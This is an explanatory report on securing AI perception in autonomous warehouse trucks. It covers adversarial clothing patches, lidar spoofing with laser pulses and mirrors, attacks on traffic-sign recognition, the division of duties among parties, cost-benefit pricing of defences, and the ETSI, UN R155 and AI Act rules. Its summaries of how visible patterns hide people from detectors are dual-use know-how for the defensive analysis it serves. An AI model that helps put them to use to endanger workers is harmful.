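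Another experiment in the same paper shows how a weak defence can pass a test that uses only patches of the usual size. The defence limits unusually strong signals inside the detector. Against those patches, it kept average precision above 53%, compared with 37% for an undefended detector. This advantage disappeared when the researchers made the patches one and a half times as wide and designed them with the defence in mind.

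Filters are still worth having, because a worker who copies a pattern from the internet probably won't have adapted it to evade the truck maker's filter. Evtimov and colleagues recommend leaving the model unchanged and guarding it with separate defences, which engineers can update faster. But they found the methods for screening inputs less robust than the models they protect, so the small firm can't leave this row entirely to the truck maker's developers.

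It is less clear how much retraining could help the small firm. One of the nine defended detectors was adversarially trained, and the clothes worked against it too. But its engineers had trained it against faint pixel changes, so the result doesn't show that training on patterned clothes would fail.

### Whether physical attacks mostly fail

Gupta and Dasgupta concluded that most attacks fail in the physical world and did not yet justify much effort beyond ordinary security. They relied on experiments in which researchers made faint changes to pictures and then printed them. Printing made the changes less effective, and in some tests stopped them working altogether. This is still good evidence about faint changes. Gupta and Dasgupta recognised that patches are different because people can easily see them, but their general conclusion doesn't hold for an attacker willing to use something visible.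 The clothes are a counterexample, because they deceived the person detector. The small firm might have prevented this by training on similar patterns, and the warehouse could have prevented it by issuing plain workwear.

Attacks on lidar can also work. Suppose the trucks find their way around the building by matching each lidar scan of the walls and racks to earlier ones. In *D-SLAMSpoof*, Nagata, Koide and colleagues (2026) attacked this kind of positioning indoors, using a lidar and a motion sensor mounted much as they would be on a mobile robot. A device beside the route fired laser pulses into the lidar so that it recorded surfaces that weren't there. Three positioning programs were wrong by at least three metres in nearly 100% of runs, although the runs replayed recorded sensor data with different random starting values and were not separate physical attacks. An earlier attack, *SLAMSpoof*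 (2025), produced errors of more than 4.2 metres in tests on ground vehicles.

The small firm couldn't have done anything about this attack, because it deceived the positioning software, not the person detector. The lidar's manufacturer could have made the attack much harder by randomising the timing of the pulses. This protection is incomplete, because stronger attacks have had some success against newer sensors.

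The truck maker could have bought a lidar with that protection, or compared the lidar's estimate of the truck's movement with one from the wheels and motion sensors. In simulations by Nagata and colleagues, such a comparison detected 97% of the errors that attacks caused, and 96% of its alarms were correct. They found the comparison difficult to tune without knowing the route, so the warehouse would have to supply the route.

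Some attacks on lidar require no electronics. In *Seeing is Deceiving* (2025), researchers used flat mirrors to make objects appear or disappear in real-world experiments, and showed that these errors could trigger hazardous driving. Randomised pulses would presumably not help, because a mirror returns the lidar's own pulses. The warehouse is best placed to keep mirrors out of its aisles, along with polished steel sheets that might have the same effect by accident.

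Attacks have succeeded much less often in tests on finished products. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested four car models sold in the United States against three published methods of hiding traffic signs. The methods' reported success rate averaged 51.6% against detectors they weren't designed to attack. Wang and colleagues drove the cars at 5 mph across a rooftop car park on sunny afternoons. They tested 30 combinations of car, sign and attack, three times each, and 28 of them never worked. The other two worked every time, both against the stop-sign function of the same car, which made the overall success rate 6.67%.

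Wang and colleagues suggest that memory explains part of the difference. Three of the four cars stored a sign that had been visible for only a second, and still had it in memory a minute after the researchers hid it. An attacker has to keep the sign hidden from such a car during its whole approach. Memory can't be the whole explanation, because the car with the vulnerable stop-sign function had it, and the one car without memory resisted every attack. Memory also has a drawback, because a false sign detected for only a moment will stay in memory too.

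Only the maker of the vulnerable car, working with the sign detector's supplier if there was one, could have prevented the two successful attacks. A driver could only watch the road. The maker could have tested the car against published attacks before selling it, and Wang and colleagues have since reported the weakness to the maker.

Deceiving one component may not change what a vehicle does. Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025) reviewed 121 papers on attacks and defences in *SoK: How Sensor Attacks Disrupt Autonomous Vehicles*. They found that tracking software tolerates an occasional missed detection, that an error far from the vehicle may not affect its path, and that a camera may still detect an object that an attacker has removed from the lidar data. Of the 59 attacks on object detection or positioning, however, researchers had tested only four on systems that combine sensors. Khan and colleagues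 found physical tests in only 15 of the 48 studies they reviewed, so it is unclear from these surveys how many of the remaining attacks would work on a real vehicle.

Khan and colleagues also simulated an attack on the rule for reconciling sensors. They added a fake pedestrian to recorded camera images and placed matching lidar points at the same spot. They don't claim to have shown that anyone could produce these signals on a real road. If someone could, the truck maker would have to provide the defence, because the camera and lidar suppliers each see only their own sensor's data.

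Gupta and Dasgupta were right about faint changes, and published attacks on traffic signs mostly failed against commercial cars. But visible patterns and false laser pulses have often fooled individual components, and a warehouse truck that relies on a single camera to decide when to stop may have few other safeguards. In physical tests by Zheng and colleagues, average precision rose from 60% close to the camera to 85% at nine metres, and defences did worst when the patch roughly faced the camera. These conditions, which suit the attacker best, arise when a truck drives straight towards a worker.

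### An extended table for the warehouse

For each point of attack, the table below lists one party in the warehouse example that must act, another that must check the work, and a third that must be told about it. A changed input has three rows because the small firm controls how the model responds to a strange vest, the truck maker controls any filter, and the warehouse controls what people wear. The checking includes adaptive attacks because they can occur at any point.

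| Point of attack | Must act | Must check | Must be told |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Small firm: record where pictures came from and inspect the labels | Testing team, using its own pictures | Truck maker |
| Model structure and internal numbers | Small firm: vet bought-in components and digitally sign the finished model | Testing team, by comparing the output with another model's | Truck maker |
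| Model's response to unusual clothing and objects | Small firm: train on known patterns | Testing team, using patterns designed to beat the finished truck | Warehouse, which needs to know what still fails |
| Pictures about to enter the model | Truck maker: run and update a filter | Testing team, using attacks designed to beat the filter | Small firm, because the filter alters what its model receives |
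| Clothing, mirrors and other objects on site | Warehouse: issue plain vests and keep reflective surfaces out of the aisles | Truck maker, on site visits | Workers and visiting drivers |
| Cameras and lidar | Truck maker: choose resistant sensors and detect covered lenses | Testing team | Warehouse, whose staff clean the sensors |
| Link from sensor to computer | Truck maker: encrypt the data and verify its source | Testing team | Warehouse |
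| Truck's operating system | Truck maker: restrict access and install security updates | Testing team | Warehouse |
| Rule for combining sensors | Truck maker: stop the truck when the sensors seriously disagree | Testing team, on the complete truck | Small firm |
| Threshold and other settings | Truck maker: lock the approved values | Testing team, before any change takes effect | Small firm |
| Repeated trials by an attacker | Warehouse: report anyone experimenting with the trucks' reactions | Truck maker, by comparing reports from its customers | Small firm |

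The threshold row would have prevented the accident that followed the change to 0.6, because the testers would have had to approve the change and the small firm could have warned them about it. The row on unusual clothing makes such warnings mandatory.

The truck maker has to act in six of the eleven rows, because it assembles the parts and is often the only party that can change how they work together. The small firm has to act in three, which suggests that it could do everything possible and still leave most of the system undefended. The number of rows doesn't measure effort, though, since collecting and checking thousands of pictures may take far longer than locking a setting. Comparing costs could lead the parties to reassign some of these duties. For example, the warehouse might pay the truck maker to inspect the aisles, and then somebody else would have to check the inspections.

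### Signs of a bad assignment

When every component has an owner, it is easy to miss a point of attack that has none. Suppose the camera's supplier tests the camera, the lidar's supplier tests the lidar, and both pass. Nobody has tested what the truck does when the camera detects a person and the lidar does not. A parts list won't reveal this gap, because the rule for combining the sensors' outputs is a few lines of code, not a purchased part. Someone is more likely to find the gap by tracing a single image from the camera to the brakes and naming the person responsible for each step.

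Giving a task two owners can be as bad as giving it none. If the truck maker publishes security updates and expects the warehouse to install them, while the warehouse assumes that the trucks update themselves, the updates may never be installed, even though both believe the operating system is being taken care of. Gupta and Dasgupta's last row creates a similar risk by assigning adaptive attacks to both data scientists and network staff. The solution is to divide the task until each part has one owner, for instance by making one party responsible for publishing the updates and the other for installing them. Two parties can still check the same defence, as long as neither skips its check because it is relying on the other.

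A party may seem suited to being responsible for a defence but lack the access it requires. Nagata and colleagues describe an earlier defence against false laser pulses that needs the lidar's raw signal, which most commercial sensors don't make available. A contract that required the truck maker to use this defence would give it a duty it couldn't carry out. Either the lidar's manufacturer has to implement the defence, or the truck maker has to use a method that works with the data it can get, such as the comparison with the wheels.

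One way to test access is to ask each owner to make a small, harmless change at its own point of attack and show the result on one truck. If the small firm has to email the truck maker to change the threshold, the truck maker is the threshold's real owner. The test needs repeating when contracts change, because the small firm's contract might end while its model is still running on all 40 trucks, leaving three rows of the table without an owner.

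## Using a stakeholder analysis to set security priorities

The extended table for the warehouse has eleven rows of duties, and the parties probably can't afford all of them at once. A stakeholder analysis can help them decide where to start. It is a structured account of who can affect a system, who is affected by it, and what each can do or lose. To turn that account into a budget, someone also has to estimate how much each attack would cost and how much of that cost each defence would prevent.

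### Where the method comes from

Stakeholder analysis began as a tool for company executives. The word "stakeholder" appears in a 1963 memo from the Stanford Research Institute, and the philosopher R. Edward Freeman popularized the idea in a 1984 book on strategic management. As Freeman recalls in *The Stakeholder Approach Revisited* (2004), the book grew out of a one-week course for executives at AT&T. The course defined a stakeholder as anyone who can affect whether a corporation achieves its goals, or who is affected by its pursuit of them. Managers needed an explicit strategy for each group.

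The course took the viewpoint of senior managers and taught them to worry about a group if the group could affect the firm, or if the firm affected the group and the group could reciprocate. A visiting driver knocked down by a truck may be unable to reciprocate, so a security analysis has to include people who can be hurt even if they can do nothing in return. Freeman also came to regard the book as "overly analytical" and warned that managers can hide behind analysis. A warehouse manager who charted workers' interests without talking to any workers would be doing that.

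A broad definition of "stakeholder" produces long lists. *Toward a Theory of Stakeholder Identification and Salience* (Mitchell, Agle and Wood, 1997) sorts stakeholders by three attributes. Power is the ability to bring about the outcome one wants. Legitimacy means that other people regard a claim as proper, and urgency means that the claim is important and can't wait. Managers should pay most attention to stakeholders with all three.

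Two of the combinations are especially useful for security. Mitchell and colleagues call a stakeholder "dependent" if it has a legitimate and urgent claim but no power, so somebody else has to press it. The kneeling worker in the warehouse is an example. A stakeholder with power and urgency but no legitimacy, such as the colleague with a grudge, is "dangerous". The theory describes which claims managers notice, though, and they may overlook a dependent stakeholder who has the most to lose.

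### Comparing power with exposure

A stakeholder analysis adapted for security has three steps. The analyst first lists the parties, including possible attackers, and then records what each can change, what it knows and what it stands to lose. The last step is to look for places where the party that could prevent a loss is not the party that would suffer it.

| Party | Can change | Knows | Stands to lose |
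|---|---|---|---|
| Small firm | Training pictures, the model | How quickly detections drop as the threshold rises | Its contract and reputation |
| Testing team | The attacks it tries, the standard for a pass | How the trucks fail under test | Future work |
| Truck maker | Sensors, filter, threshold, updates | Complaints from all its customers | Sales, the cost of a recall, legal claims |
| Warehouse managers | Clothing, layout, working hours, whether the trucks run at all | Where people really walk | Working time, goods, legal claims |
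| Workers | Their own movements, what they report | Near misses that nobody else saw | Life and health |
| Visiting drivers | Almost nothing | Perhaps not even that the trucks rely on cameras | Life and health |
| Colleague with a grudge | Patterns on vests, objects in aisles, lenses | Routes, shifts, published attacks | Job and liberty, if caught |

The best way to fill in the third column is to ask the parties. The truck maker and a testing team that has never visited the site may both assume that people in warehouses stand up.

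The warehouse's staff can clean a dirty or covered lens, and the warehouse loses working time if the trucks stop, so its managers have a good reason to check the lenses. When the truck maker raises the threshold to 0.6, it gets fewer complaints about needless stops, but the workers bear nearly all the additional danger. Because the party that controls the threshold has little exposure to the harm, the threshold deserves attention early, even though changing it back takes almost no work.

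Visiting drivers are the most extreme case. They have as much to lose as the workers, but they know less, and no manager sees them every day. An analysis that listed only firms with contracts would omit them.

### Hidden suppliers and four responses to harm

A buyer can also omit a party because it has never heard of it. Hopkins, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention*, apply stakeholder analysis to AI supply chains, the networks of firms that supply one another with models, data and tools. They distinguish six roles:

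- infrastructure providers, which supply chips, data centres and cloud services
- data providers
- model providers
- intermediaries, which offer services such as fine-tuning or monitoring
- user-facing firms, which deliver the finished product
- users and consumers

For the warehouse, this list adds at least one party, the cloud company that might store the small firm's model and distribute its updates. An intruder there could alter an update before it reached any truck. The list is less helpful at the customer end of the chain, where it puts the warehouse and its workers in the same category even though only the warehouse can cancel a contract. It also has no separate category for testers.

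Hopkins and colleagues also distinguish four responses to harm. Recourse stops it, repair corrects it and tries to restore the injured party's earlier position, reparation compensates for it, and prevention keeps it from happening. After the accident with the raised threshold, the warehouse could park the trucks (recourse), the truck maker could restore the approved setting (repair), somebody could pay the injured worker (reparation), and the truck maker could lock the setting so that nobody can change it without a test (prevention).

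Each response has to be achievable, and the necessary parties have to agree to it or be made to accept it. These requirements are a good check on the table of power and exposure. The worker is the person hurt, but apart from staying out of the aisles, they can't carry out any of the four responses without someone else's cooperation.

The main example is a hypothetical hospital that uses one company's model to transcribe doctors' notes and another's to estimate each patient's risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The transcription company releases an update that is better overall but worse at a few medical terms when doctors with certain accents say them. The errors enter the patients' records, which the sepsis model reads, and some of its estimates become wrong. Several hospitals drop the sepsis model, whose maker may not know that the transcription company exists.

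The available remedies depend on who owns each component. If one firm owned the whole chain, it could find the fault by testing its components against each other, but it would have little incentive to admit the fault, and a hospital would find it expensive to leave. If the suppliers were independent, the hospital could easily switch to another sepsis model, but the new model might rely on the same faulty notes. Hopkins and colleagues see an advantage in a third arrangement, where one company makes all the models but an independent firm runs the records system. The independent firm could monitor both the updates and their effects on patients, but it would need an incentive to do so.

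The warehouse could make the same mistake as the hospital. Replacing its trucks with a rival's would not protect anyone from patterned clothing if the rival also buys its detector from the small firm. The managers should ask who trained the rival's model before counting the rival as an alternative. The hospital example is a thought experiment, and the study includes no interviews or fieldwork, so it helps identify who might block a remedy but can't show how often this happens.

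### Attackers and bystanders

Ordinary stakeholder analysis barely covers people who want the system to fail. Davis, Chen and colleagues (2025) include adversaries in the standard list of stakeholders in *A Guide to Stakeholder Analysis for Cybersecurity Researchers*. They wrote the guide because the USENIX Security conference began requiring a stakeholder-based ethics analysis with every paper submitted for 2026. The guide is about the effects of research and doesn't cover budgets, but two of its ideas also apply to setting security priorities.

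Stakeholders can be direct, meaning they take part in the work, or indirect, meaning its consequences affect them. The same party can move between these groups. For example, adversaries are indirect stakeholders in the general list, but direct ones in a worked example about a tool for finding flaws in networking software, because they could use the tool themselves.

Attackers also respond to what defenders publish. In the warehouse, the testers should tell the managers which patterns still hide a person from the trucks. If the managers pin the patterns to a noticeboard so that workers can avoid them, the colleague with a grudge also learns what to print. The managers could instead give workers a simple rule, such as plain vests only, and keep the details between themselves and the small firm. Davis and colleagues point out that a stakeholder analysis can improve a threat model (the engineers'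 description of who might attack and how) by revealing assumptions that an attacker could exploit.

*AI Security Map* (Kato, Hasegawa and colleagues, 2025) follows attacks further, from the technical fault to the people it hurts. It lists 36 kinds of harm outside the system: 12 to people who use the AI (consumers), 13 to people who don't (non-consumers), nine to society and two to the system's providers. These are counts of categories, not injuries, but they suggest how much an analysis limited to customers would miss.

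The map can show how the pattern on the vest leads to an injury. The pattern manipulates the model's output, so the system no longer gives the results it should. This failure of integrity makes the truck unsafe, and the truck injures a worker. Kato and colleagues conclude that integrity has the most influence on the system's other properties. They also describe longer chains in which one harm outside the system leads to another. The Kenwood alarm followed such a chain, in which a false detection led to a police response and the handcuffing of four teenagers.

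For an attack of this type, the map's integrity entries recommend adversarial training, methods for detecting doctored inputs, and mathematical guarantees about the model, all of which require machine learning expertise. The map lists a fail-safe mechanism only under safety, so a manager who stopped reading at integrity would conclude that the small firm had to do everything. The map also doesn't give the size or probability of the harms, as Kato and colleagues acknowledge, so a manager can't use it to decide which defence to buy first.

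### Pricing four defences

Suppose the parties estimate the losses from three attacks. The expected yearly loss from each attack is the probability that it succeeds that year multiplied by its cost. The figures below are invented and separate from the retraining costs used earlier.

| Attack | Yearly probability | Cost in euros | Expected yearly loss in euros |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patterned clothing hides a worker from a truck | 0.02 | 2,000,000 | 40,000 |
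| Somebody tampers with a lens | 0.05 | 400,000 | 20,000 |
| An altered model update reaches the trucks | 0.01 | 5,000,000 | 50,000 |

A probability of 0.02 means one such accident every 50 years on average. The altered update is the least likely attack but has the highest expected loss, because it could affect all 40 trucks at once.

Four defences are available. The small firm could retrain its model to resist patterns, which would cost 60,000 euros a year and cut the clothing loss by 40%. The truck maker could add a second kind of sensor for 15,000, which would cut the clothing loss by 80% and the lens loss by 50%. Digitally signing the updates, so that trucks reject altered ones, would cost 5,000 and cut the update loss by 90%. The warehouse could check the lenses for 4,000, which would cut the lens loss by 60%.

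The net value of a defence is the loss it avoids minus its cost. For the second sensor, this is 0.8 × 40,000 + 0.5 × 20,000 − 15,000 = 27,000 euros a year. The last column of the next table gives the value of each defence once the parties have adopted those above it.

| Defence | Yearly cost | Loss avoided alone | Net value alone | Net value in sequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signed updates | 5,000 | 45,000 | +40,000 | +40,000 |
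| Second sensor | 15,000 | 42,000 | +27,000 | +27,000 |
| Lens checks | 4,000 | 12,000 | +8,000 | +2,000 |
| Robust retraining | 60,000 | 16,000 | −44,000 | −56,800 |

The lens checks lose most of their net value because the second sensor has already halved the lens loss to 10,000 euros. The checks would remove 60% of this, saving 6,000 euros, or 2,000 after their cost of 4,000. Retraining is also worth less with the sensor fitted, because only 8,000 euros of the clothing loss remains. The small firm would spend 60,000 euros on retraining to save 3,200.

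The parties should therefore adopt the first three defences but not the retraining. They would spend 24,000 euros a year and reduce the expected losses from 110,000 to 17,000, for a net gain of 69,000. Adding the separate values of the three defences would give 75,000, which is too high because it counts some of the lens loss twice.

The order in which defences are added affects how much credit each party can claim. If the warehouse begins its lens checks before the truck maker fits the sensor, the checks are worth 8,000 euros and the sensor only 21,000. Together they are worth 29,000 in either order. A party that wants others to help pay for its defence will want that defence counted first, so it is better to agree on the whole set of defences before discussing who contributed what.

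These sums assume that each defence removes the same share of the remaining loss regardless of which other defences are in place. But two defences often catch the same cases. If the second sensor already detects most of the lenses that the staff would have noticed, the checks may remove far less than 60% of the remaining loss. If they removed less than 40%, they would cost more than they save.

### Ten times as many clothing attacks

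If patterned clothing became a popular prank and the yearly probability of a successful attack rose from 0.02 to 0.2, the expected loss from these attacks would rise to 400,000 euros a year. Retraining alone would save 160,000 euros and cost 60,000, for a net saving of 100,000 euros a year.

The second sensor would still be worth 315,000 euros on its own, however, so the parties should still fit it before they retrain. It would reduce the clothing loss to 80,000 euros. Retraining would then cost 60,000 and save 32,000, a net loss of 28,000. By fitting the sensor, the truck maker could prevent more of the harm than retraining would, for a quarter of the price. The parties would miss this if they compared retraining only with doing nothing, because retraining would then look like an excellent investment.

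Retraining is worthwhile only if the original yearly probability of a successful attack is above 0.375 with the sensor fitted (about three successful attacks every eight years), or above 0.075 without it.

Sharing the cost among customers helps here, as it did in the comparison with plain vests. At the original clothing loss, retraining would pay for itself if four warehouses shared the cost, or if 19 did when all their trucks already had the second sensor.

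### Whether most systems need a robust model

The result for the warehouse agrees with a more general argument by Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2025). In *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, they argue that most organisations don't immediately need a robust model (one that an attacker can't easily mislead), because attacks on their models are unlikely or something outside the model can stop the attacks more cheaply.

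Part of the argument is about ordinary accuracy, which robust training usually reduces. Let $A$ be the accuracy of a normal model, $z$ the accuracy lost by making it robust, and $p$ the share of inputs that are attacks. An ordinary error costs $c_n$ and an error caused by an attack costs $c_a$. Raff and colleagues assume that every attack on the normal model succeeds, and that the robust model is wrong about attacks only as often as it is wrong about everything else. Both assumptions favour the robust model. Ignoring the cost of training, the two models are equally good when

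$$c_a\,p\,(A-z)=c_n\,(1-p)\,z$$

The left side is the saving on attacks, and the right side is the cost of additional ordinary errors. If both kinds of error cost the same, the equation reduces to $z=pA$. If the normal model is 95% accurate and 1% of inputs are attacks, the robust model can lose at most 0.95 percentage points of accuracy, so it has to be at least 94.05% accurate.

Real models lose more accuracy than that. Madry and colleagues' adversarially trained model lost 7.9 percentage points on clean pictures and gained 42.3 on attacked ones. If errors on clean and attacked pictures are equally harmful, it would make fewer errors overall only if attackers had altered more than about 16% of the pictures, and few cameras face a rate anywhere near that.

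The answer changes if an attack does more damage than an ordinary error. At a hundred times the damage, the same model would be worth using once attackers altered about 0.2% of the pictures. Raff and colleagues recognise that assuming equal damage is unrealistic. In their example, a bank that lends money by mistake may recover it from an honest borrower but not from a criminal who has moved it abroad. In the warehouse, the ratio depends on the kind of error. Missing a person does the same harm whether it happens because of a pattern or by accident, but far more harm than a needless stop for a coat on a hook.

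The computing needed for training also counts against robustness. Raff and colleagues estimate that a robust model takes 100 to over 1,000 times as much as a normal one. This seems high for ordinary adversarial training, where the computing grows roughly with the number of attack steps engineers try on each picture, often about ten. Their case doesn't depend on the estimate, since the loss of accuracy is often reason enough not to use a robust model.

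They recommend several cheaper measures. Digital signatures on each training picture and its label would reveal later tampering, but they wouldn't stop a dishonest labeller from signing a wrong label. Hand-written rules can limit when a system relies on its model. Regular retraining on new data can make an attack obsolete. Random audits, in which people carefully check a sample of the model's output, can establish an upper limit on how common attacks are. If auditors check 300 randomly chosen pictures and find no attacks, they can be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% of the pictures are attacks.

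This ceiling is much less useful for a rare and very harmful attack. A patterned vest that appears in only a few seconds of video a year might still get someone killed, but auditors could check thousands of pictures without coming across it.

Earlier work supports the emphasis on cost. In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) argued that economics drives both attack and defence, and that the purpose of a defence is to make an attack more expensive. They found that security staff gave low priority to the sophisticated attacks in research papers because the attackers they had seen used simpler methods. The head of AI at the security company Sophos said that the expensive part for a criminal was building a tool that could produce many varied attacks without leaving an obvious signature, rather than computing the attack. That was a fair description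 of online crime in 2022, but somebody who wants to hurt one colleague doesn't need such a tool, because one vest is enough and its pattern can be copied from published work.

Raff and colleagues also reviewed eight documented attacks and concluded that all but a few victims had better options than a robust model. In one attack, which is close to the warehouse example, researchers designed a printed sticker that, when worn on a hat, prevented a face-recognition system from identifying the wearer. Raff and colleagues recommend measures such as changing the threshold over time or having a person crop out the sticker, and observe that such an obvious sticker would draw attention to its wearer. This works at a guarded entrance, but there may be nobody to look in a warehouse aisle, and an attacker who has stuck the pattern on somebody else's vest doesn't mind if people notice the wearer.

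The review found robust models most useful when a data theft has given attackers detailed knowledge of the model, or when customers receive the model itself and a determined attacker can take it apart. An antivirus program had this second weakness, and attackers could learn from it which pieces of text would make a harmful file look safe. The small firm's detector has the same weakness if the trucks carry it on board. Raff and colleagues add that commercially successful suppliers of models to other firms should take robustness seriously, and the small firm could become such a supplier.

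This argument therefore suits the warehouse better than the small firm. The warehouse should not wait for a robust model, because a second sensor would protect its workers sooner and for less money. The small firm sells every customer a product with the same weakness, so it should at least find out what robust training would cost and how well it would work against patterned clothes.

### Guesses, adaptation and people outside the budget

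Nobody knows the probability that patterned clothing will cause an accident in a particular warehouse. Raff and colleagues make clear that their likelihood ratings for different kinds of attack are their own judgment, and the warehouse's operator would have even less evidence. It is often easier to calculate how high the probability would have to be to change the decision.

The second sensor is worth its cost if the probability of a clothing accident is above about 0.003 a year, or one in 320 years. The truck maker should fit it even if the estimate of 0.02 is six times too high. Signed updates are worth their cost if an altered update would otherwise get through more than once in 900 years. The case for lens checks is much weaker. With the second sensor fitted, they are worth their cost only if the yearly probability of tampering is above 0.033, and the estimate was 0.05. Any effort to improve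 the estimates should go into the probability of tampering, perhaps by counting how often staff find a lens dirty or covered.

This helps when a probability is uncertain but stable. However, attackers also change their methods in response to defenses, while the calculation assumes that the frequency of attacks doesn't depend on the defenses. If the second sensor is a lidar, the colleague with a grudge might turn to mirrors, and if the updates are signed, an intruder might try the cameras instead.

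Suppose that attackers learn to deceive both sensors and the second sensor cuts the clothing loss by only 30%. At the original probability, it would still be worth 7,000 euros a year. At the higher probability, it would leave a clothing loss of 280,000 euros, and retraining would save 112,000 euros of this at a cost of 60,000. Retraining is worthwhile at that probability if the sensor cuts the loss by less than 62.5% and the retrained model still removes 40% of what is left. The 40% figure may be optimistic, since the patterned clothes described earlier defeated a detector with adversarial training along with eight other defences. Raff and colleagues expect that attacks on models will eventually become the easiest option as firms improve their other security, and they advise companies to include robustness in their long-term plans. The warehouse should therefore repeat the calculation after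 any new defence or reported attack.

A more serious problem is that the budget may leave out losses that fall on other people. Suppose that the warehouse bears only 300,000 of the 2,000,000 euros that a clothing accident costs, in lost working time and higher insurance premiums, and the injured worker bears the rest. If the warehouse had to pay for the second sensor and counted only its own losses, the clothing loss would be 6,000 euros a year and the sensor would save 4,800 of it. With the 10,000 saved on lenses, the total saving would be 14,800 euros, 200 less than the sensor costs. A manager could therefore reject the sensor without making an arithmetic error, even though it would prevent four out of five of the accidents that patterned clothing would cause.

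The remedy is for the parties to base the calculation on the whole loss, whoever bears it, and only then negotiate in the contract who pays. This calculation still puts a price on an injury, and the workers may not accept that price. They could ask for a limit on the danger that applies whatever a defence costs, such as a rule that no truck runs in an aisle with people in it unless two kinds of sensor are working. The parties would then use the calculation to find the cheapest way of meeting the limit. Somebody would have to ask the workers first, and a representative could speak for both them and the visiting drivers, who will probably not be on site when the managers set the budget.

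## Writing the division of duties into standards and contracts

A duty binds a party when a law imposes it or when the party has signed a contract that contains it. Without either, the parties could agree on a budget and still do nothing about it. If the truck maker promises at a meeting to lock the threshold and then forgets, the warehouse can only complain. Technical standards offer wording that lawyers can copy into laws and contracts, but most are voluntary until a law or contract makes them compulsory.

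### The European baseline standard

ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (EN 304 223) sets minimum security requirements for AI systems intended for deployment. Its 13 principles run from design to disposal, and it divides the work among five roles. ETSI, one of Europe's official standards bodies, adopted the standard on 8 December 2025. National standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to publish it and withdraw any conflicting national standards.

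| Role in the standard | Who holds it | In the warehouse |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Whoever creates or adapts an AI model or system | The small firm and the truck maker |
| System operator | Whoever builds an AI system into its own operations or maintains it, including firms that do this for others under contract | The warehouse, and the truck maker if it services the trucks |
| Data custodian | Whoever controls permission to use the data and keeps the data intact | The small firm for training pictures, the warehouse for its own footage |
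| End-user | Employees and consumers who use the system | Workers who load and direct the trucks |
| Affected entity | People and technologies that need not interact with the system | Visiting drivers, most likely |

I say "most likely" for the visiting drivers because ETSI defines affected entities as those "not directly affected" by AI systems or by decisions based on them. Taken literally, this excludes a driver knocked down by a truck. The drafters probably meant people who are affected by the system without using it, and a contract should include its own definition of the group.

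The roles fit the five parties in this report only loosely. The truck maker, as vendor, can be both developer and operator. Testers have no role of their own and appear only as people whom developers and operators should hire. It is also unclear whether a firm that supplies a camera with no AI in it has any duties.

In ETSI's documents, "shall" marks a requirement and "should" a recommendation, so a supplier can ignore every recommendation and still comply. Four of the requirements are especially important for perception systems.

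Developers and operators must make sure their systems withstand adversarial attacks, unexpected inputs and failures. This duty binds the small firm, the truck maker and probably the warehouse, but it doesn't divide the work among them or set a pass mark. No detector withstands every printed pattern, so a contract has to specify which attacks the detector must withstand and how often.

A developer that finds a threat it can't resolve must tell the operators, who must tell the end-users. If the small firm knows of patterns that hide people from its model, the warning has to reach the workers. Nobody has to warn the visiting drivers, and the level of detail in the warning is only recommended.

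Any new or changed setting shall trigger a new review of the security risks, at any stage of the system's life. The truck maker would therefore have had to review those risks before raising the threshold to 0.6. But it could argue that a worker kneeling down is a safety matter, since no attacker was involved. A contract can rule out that argument by requiring the same review for accident risks.

Finally, developers shall provide security updates where possible and notify the operators, who shall deliver them to end-users. The operator therefore has to install the updates. If the truck maker also services the trucks, there are two operators, and the contract has to name which one installs them.

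A buyer that writes only "the supplier shall comply with EN 304 223" gets less than it may expect, because some of the standard's provisions are recommendations. Developers "should" share their test findings with operators, and both "should" use independent security testers, but neither is required. The buyer has to list the recommendations it wants and turn them into obligations. The standard also lets an operator choose its controls according to cost and its own corporate risk tolerance, so a warehouse could comply while ignoring the losses that fall on its workers.

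ETSI's *A world first* (2026) presents the standard as a way to help meet the security provisions of the EU's AI Act. The examples it gives from the accompanying guide are chatbots, a model that generates text and images, fraud detection and legal research. Buyers of driverless trucks will have to work out for themselves how the guidance applies to their systems.

### How car makers bind their suppliers

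Car makers have had longer to work on this. UNECE's *UN Regulation No. 155* (2025), first adopted in 2020, makes cybersecurity a condition for approving new types of vehicle. The manufacturer needs a certified cybersecurity management system, as the testing company UL explains in *Managing Cybersecurity Risk Across Automotive Supply Chains*. This is a set of processes for finding and handling risks throughout a vehicle's life.

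The Vehicle Certification Agency, the British approval authority, states in *Cyber Security and Software Updating* that only the vehicle manufacturer can obtain approval. The manufacturer has to identify the risks that its suppliers introduce and pass security requirements down to them, and the official interpretation of the regulation suggests using contracts to do so. The firm that trained a car's pedestrian detector therefore owes its duties to the manufacturer, and the regulator has no direct authority over the firm.

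Many of these contracts follow ISO/SAE 21434, an international standard from 2021. *Cyber Security Management System*, Deloitte's guide for suppliers, calls the standard the baseline for both customers and suppliers. The standard divides the work through a cybersecurity interface agreement. Customer and supplier each name a contact, then list the security activities and who performs them, and agree on what information to exchange, the milestones, and when security support will end. The standard recommends a matrix that shows, for each activity, who does the work, who approves it, who supports it, and who must be consulted or informed.

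In one row for a pedestrian detector, the supplier might be responsible for analysing attacks on the model, while the car maker approves the analysis and the camera's manufacturer supports it. The matrix resembles the extended table for the warehouse, except that the car maker approving the work is also the customer and, unlike an independent tester, wants the car on sale by a certain date.

An interface agreement covers patterned clothing that fools a perception system only if the agreement lists it. Otherwise, a supplier may have set its price on the assumption that cybersecurity meant preventing computer break-ins, which would exclude this kind of attack. UN Regulation 155 covers road vehicles, so it doesn't apply to trucks inside a warehouse, but their maker can still use the same kind of agreement.

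### Article 25 of the AI Act

The AI Act directly regulates the relationship between suppliers, at least for some products. Most duties fall on the provider, broadly the firm that develops a high-risk system and sells it under its own name. High-risk systems include those for some listed uses, such as remote biometric identification and worker monitoring, and safety components in certain regulated products, such as medical devices. A device maker that sells such a component with its device under its own name is the provider, even if another firm trained the model.

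The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 25*, the European Commission's current text, lists three ways in which a buyer, distributor or integrator takes on the provider's duties:

- It puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system that is already on the market, as a hospital supplier might with another firm's scan-reading software. The two firms can still agree by contract to share the work differently.
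- It substantially modifies a high-risk system, for instance by retraining the scan reader in a way that its maker never planned for.
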